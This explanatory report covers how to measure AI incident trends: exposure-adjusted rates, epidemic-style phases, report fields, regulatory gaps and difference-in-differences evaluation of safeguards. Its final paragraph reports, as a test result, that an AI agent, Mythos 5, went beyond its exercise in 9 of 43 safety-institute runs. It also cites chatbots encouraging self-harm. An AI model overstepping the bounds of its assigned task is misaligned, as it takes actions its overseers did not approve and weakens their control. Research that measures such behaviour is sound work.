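After companies, banks and regulators adopt their measures, someone has to check whether people suffer less harm. A change in the number of recorded AI incidents isn't enough to show this, because the count also depends on how much people use AI, how readily they report harm and how interested journalists are in it.

### Why the number of incidents can mislead

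Suppose companies use an AI assistant to make one million payments in its first year and four million in its second. A public database records 100 wrongful payments in the first year and 200 in the second. Recorded incidents have doubled, but exposure has quadrupled, so the recorded rate has halved, from 100 to 50 per million payments.

The assistant has become safer by that amount only if the database recorded the same share of wrongful payments in both years. Suppose there were actually 1,000 wrongful payments in the first year, or 1,000 per million payments, and the database recorded 10% of them. The table shows four possible second years, each with 200 recorded incidents.

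| Share recorded in the second year | True number of wrongful payments | True rate per million payments | Change in the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 250 | Down by 75% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 500 | Down by 50% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.5% | 8,000 | 2,000 | Doubled |

The share could easily fall from 10% to 5% if journalists lost interest in such stories once they were no longer new. The total matters as well as the rate. In the 10% row, each payment is half as risky as before, but twice as many payments go wrong. A developer judging a safeguard needs the rate, while a government planning help for victims needs the total.

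*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six steps between a harm and its appearance in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the harm must fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of harms passed each step, only 12% would reach the database, compared with 26% if 80% passed each step. Modest improvements in reporting could therefore more than double the count.

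Databases also count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) monitor held 9,218. The monitor gathers news automatically and may treat articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor adopted its present method in November 2024, and older incidents are being reprocessed to match. Until that is finished, a jump in the count at that date may come from the change in method alone.

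Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can enter this as one incident or as one for each family. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 database entries for 2025 about deepfake investment scams on Americans, and their software's estimate of the number of victims ranged from 23 to 970,166.

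### Phases borrowed from epidemics

Public health agencies have a similar problem, because the number of recorded infections depends on how many people take a test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used broad phases to decide what to do when they couldn't trust exact numbers. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

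1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are scattered and the rate is very low.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents increase faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work.

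Abraham and colleagues tested whether software could infer these phases from the AI Incident Database, using self-driving cars because better figures exist for them. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers applied the same rules to the database and to California's collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in only 13 of 85 months (15.3%).

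Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7% of months, given how often each phase came up in each source. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, so the database was almost useless for inferring the phase.

The two sources were bound to disagree in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incident in those months, which put them in the first phase, and California's reports put no month there. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database series also included Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising the car, so the two sources didn't cover quite the same events. Even allowing for both points, the method is still unreliable, because an analyst who has only the database can't tell a month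 without crashes from one without news coverage.

Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports. They left out the Teslas, concentrated on California and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its withdrawal after the dragging in October 2023. The last two fall roughly at the start and end of the period of highest risk in California's figures. But, as the researchers acknowledge, they mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. The researchers had also already analysed California's data, so a fairer test would give the incident reports to experts who had not seen the official figures.

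There are no official figures to compare for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the number of stars on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a software site, as a stand-in for exposure, and adjusted for public attention with Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed up for the remaining 43 months, whichever reasonable settings they chose. However, a star is more like a bookmark than a record of use, and someone who makes fake nudes with a commercial app may never visit GitHub.

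Their label for those 43 months was also a judgement. By their own rules, the months belonged in "endemic and mitigated". They chose "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk in a lasting way. That may well be right, but it means that the label is not evidence that measures have failed.

### Classifying trends when exposure is uncertain

Mengesha and colleagues, in a companion to the six phases, ask only whether exposure and the rate of harm are rising or falling. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The directions of the two trends then place the harm in one of five categories.

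| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue with whatever is working |
| Unclassifiable | One or both trends unclear | One or both trends unclear | Collect better data |

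If there is no authoritative figure for exposure, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company announcements. If those don't provide enough data, experts estimate a range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, the analyst leaves the harm unclassified, which is much better than treating missing data as evidence of no harm.

American crash reports provide a real version of the invented payment example. Companies reported 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, which makes the harm "mitigating". The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation from Waymo's announcements,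 but the rate still fell unless the true figure was below about 108 million. The lower rate doesn't prove that the cars improved, since companies may have added many of the new miles on easier roads.

Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot example is less certain. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while their number rose by two-thirds. Both estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to the whole industry. After allowing for likely errors, they gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59%. The figures also count bad responses rather than injuries, so they can't show whether fewer people came to harm.

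Deepfake investment scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms could not be classified. Attackers don't announce their attempts and victims seldom report the ones that fail, so nobody knows the exposure. Wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition could not be classified either, because no public source counts how often state and local police in the United States run facial recognition searches. The difficulty arises wherever nobody has to count use, whether or not the harm is deliberate, so it is not a reason to separate misuse from accidents again.

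### What an incident report should record

To fill in a Haddon matrix and calculate a rate, an analyst needs these fields:

- Harm: what happened, to whom, how badly and to how many people.
- Timeline: the earliest contributing decisions, the event, its detection and the recovery of the people harmed.
- Mechanism: the act that did the damage, such as a payment to the wrong account.
- Intent: deliberate, unintended or unknown, and whose intent it was.
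- Factors: what people did, what the AI system could do without approval, how the technical surroundings contributed, and which rules and incentives applied.
- Safeguards: which ones were in place and whether they worked.
- Exposure: how many payments, miles or conversations took place in the same period.
- Basis: whether each answer is documented or inferred.

Mechanism and intent need separate fields partly because investigators usually learn them at different times. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) considered 27 possible grounds for deciding whether an incident needs international attention. It rejected intent because people handling an incident rarely know it at first and don't need it for that decision. International health rules likewise require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. A report can leave intent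 as "unknown" for months and still help someone find the missing check.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several current reporting forms. The most general comes from the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which offers countries a common set of 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory, narrowed down from 88. The table compares that framework and three reporting duties with the list of fields.

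| Form or duty | What helps with a matrix or a rate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | The system's autonomy, the setting, links with other systems and a wide range of people affected | Intentional misuse is in the same group of causes as overreliance and human error |
| EU serious-incident reports | Start, detection and end dates, the exact version of the product, and causes that companies can confirm later | The draft form concentrates on harm to users |
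| US crash reports | Clear triggers, such as an airbag opening or a hospital admission | Analysts have to find the mileage elsewhere |
| California's reports on self-driving tests | Both collisions and mileage | They cover one technology in one state |

A reporter has to determine intent before using either the OECD's list of causes or Hoffmann's six mechanisms. The EU's focus on users would fit many of the incidents discussed earlier poorly. For example, the woman under the Cruise car was not its user, and the people in Grok's pictures were not users of Grok.

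Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Under the European Commission's draft form, companies initially report only what went wrong and its probable cause, then give the definite causes in a final report. This is sensible, because a company required to name a root cause within days would have to guess.

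Sidhu and colleagues' own template is closer to what a matrix needs. It lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and it covers people who never used the system. But it has no field for exposure or intent. Its "end date" is the day the system returned to normal, so Meta could enter the day it repaired its assistant, even though account holders were still locked out.

The scope of a reporting system can also separate misuse from accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers incidents affecting safety and rights but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a system. If governments set up separate systems for these two kinds of incident, one office might hear about stolen Instagram accounts and another about reset links sent to strangers by mistake, and neither would notice that the same check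 was missing in both cases. A shared identifier for each AI system would help connect the reports. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) have suggested linking incident reports to public registers of the AI systems that governments use.

#### Incidents that never reach a regulator

Well-designed report fields are no use if the rules don't require a report. Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria of their own to ten real incidents, then looked at why existing laws might miss such cases. Most reporting duties under the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced models begin only after confirmed harm, so they usually wouldn't cover a near miss like the AISI test. Some thresholds are also hard for a company to apply, such as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Others are very high, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

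Existing laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. A single picture from Grok might rank as moderate harm, but thousands an hour amount to severe harm. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

For ongoing harm, such as distress among a small share of a chatbot's millions of users, Gomez and colleagues recommend the method banks use for fraud losses. The company establishes a normal level and reports any unusual rise above it. This would work only after companies had agreed on what to count and collected enough data to know what is normal. It could also make a high but steady level of harm look acceptable, so a regulator should set the limit. Gomez and colleagues designed and applied their own criteria, and other assessors might have judged some of the ten incidents differently.

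### How to show that a measure worked

Even an accurately measured fall in the rate doesn't show what caused it. Abraham and colleagues found that the adjusted risk from deepfakes fell sharply after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, or the EU's AI Act. They concluded that measures work when they reach a platform that can block the material. This is plausible, but hardly any deepfake incidents were recorded in 2020, so a few cases could have produced the fall. They also had no comparison with similar platforms that had not changed their policies.

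Introducing a safeguard in stages provides such a comparison. Suppose that in July one group of banks starts to hold large first payments to new accounts, and a second group of the same size starts the following January. The table gives invented figures for fraud losses per £1 million paid.

| Banks | January–June | July–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the hold in July | £200 | £120 | −£80 |
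| Start the hold the next January | £180 | £160 | −£20 |

Losses fell by £80 in the first group, but they also fell by £20 at banks without a hold, perhaps because the police had arrested a gang. The difference, £60, is therefore a better estimate of what the hold saved. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that losses in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the hold. Analysts can make this assumption more credible by checking that losses in the two groups moved together in earlier years. They get another test when the second group starts using the hold in January.

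If the banks draw lots to decide who goes first, the early group won't consist of the banks that were already most determined to stop fraud. All customers still get the protection within a year. If drawing lots isn't possible, analysts should at least compare banks that have similar sizes and customers.

Displacement can make the estimate much too high. Suppose some thieves moved from the first group to the second and raised losses there by £20. Without them, the second group's losses would have fallen by £40, to £140. The hold therefore saved the first group only £40, and it cost the second group £20. The net saving is £20, a third of the original estimate.

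To catch this, analysts need to track related harms as well as the one they hope to reduce. For a payment hold, these include fraud at other banks, card fraud and payments just below the size that triggers the hold. For X's restrictions on Grok's account, they include sexual images made in Grok's own app and on other nudification services. A comparison group that the same thieves can't easily reach, such as banks in another country, also helps.

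The separate intent field is useful here too. If the hold reduces mistaken payments by 30% but fraud by only 10%, thieves may be getting round it, or it may work better against mistakes. Investigators would have to look at how the remaining frauds got through to tell which.

A preventive measure can also change how often people report harm. When a bank starts to phone customers about suspicious payments, some will discover frauds they would otherwise have missed, so complaints may rise even though losses fall. Money missing from accounts is therefore a better outcome to track than complaints.

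When a harm is rare, a year without it is weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a company has a 5% chance of a large theft in any year and starts call-backs after suffering one, it has a 95% chance of avoiding another the next year even if the call-backs are useless. Researchers can instead combine the records of many companies, or a company can send its own staff fake payment requests and count how many they check.

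Developers can repeat tests of an AI agent, but they need many runs to rule out rare behaviour. Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. If a corrected version did so in none of 43 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, developers would need about 300 runs in realistic conditions, with no such behaviour in any of them.
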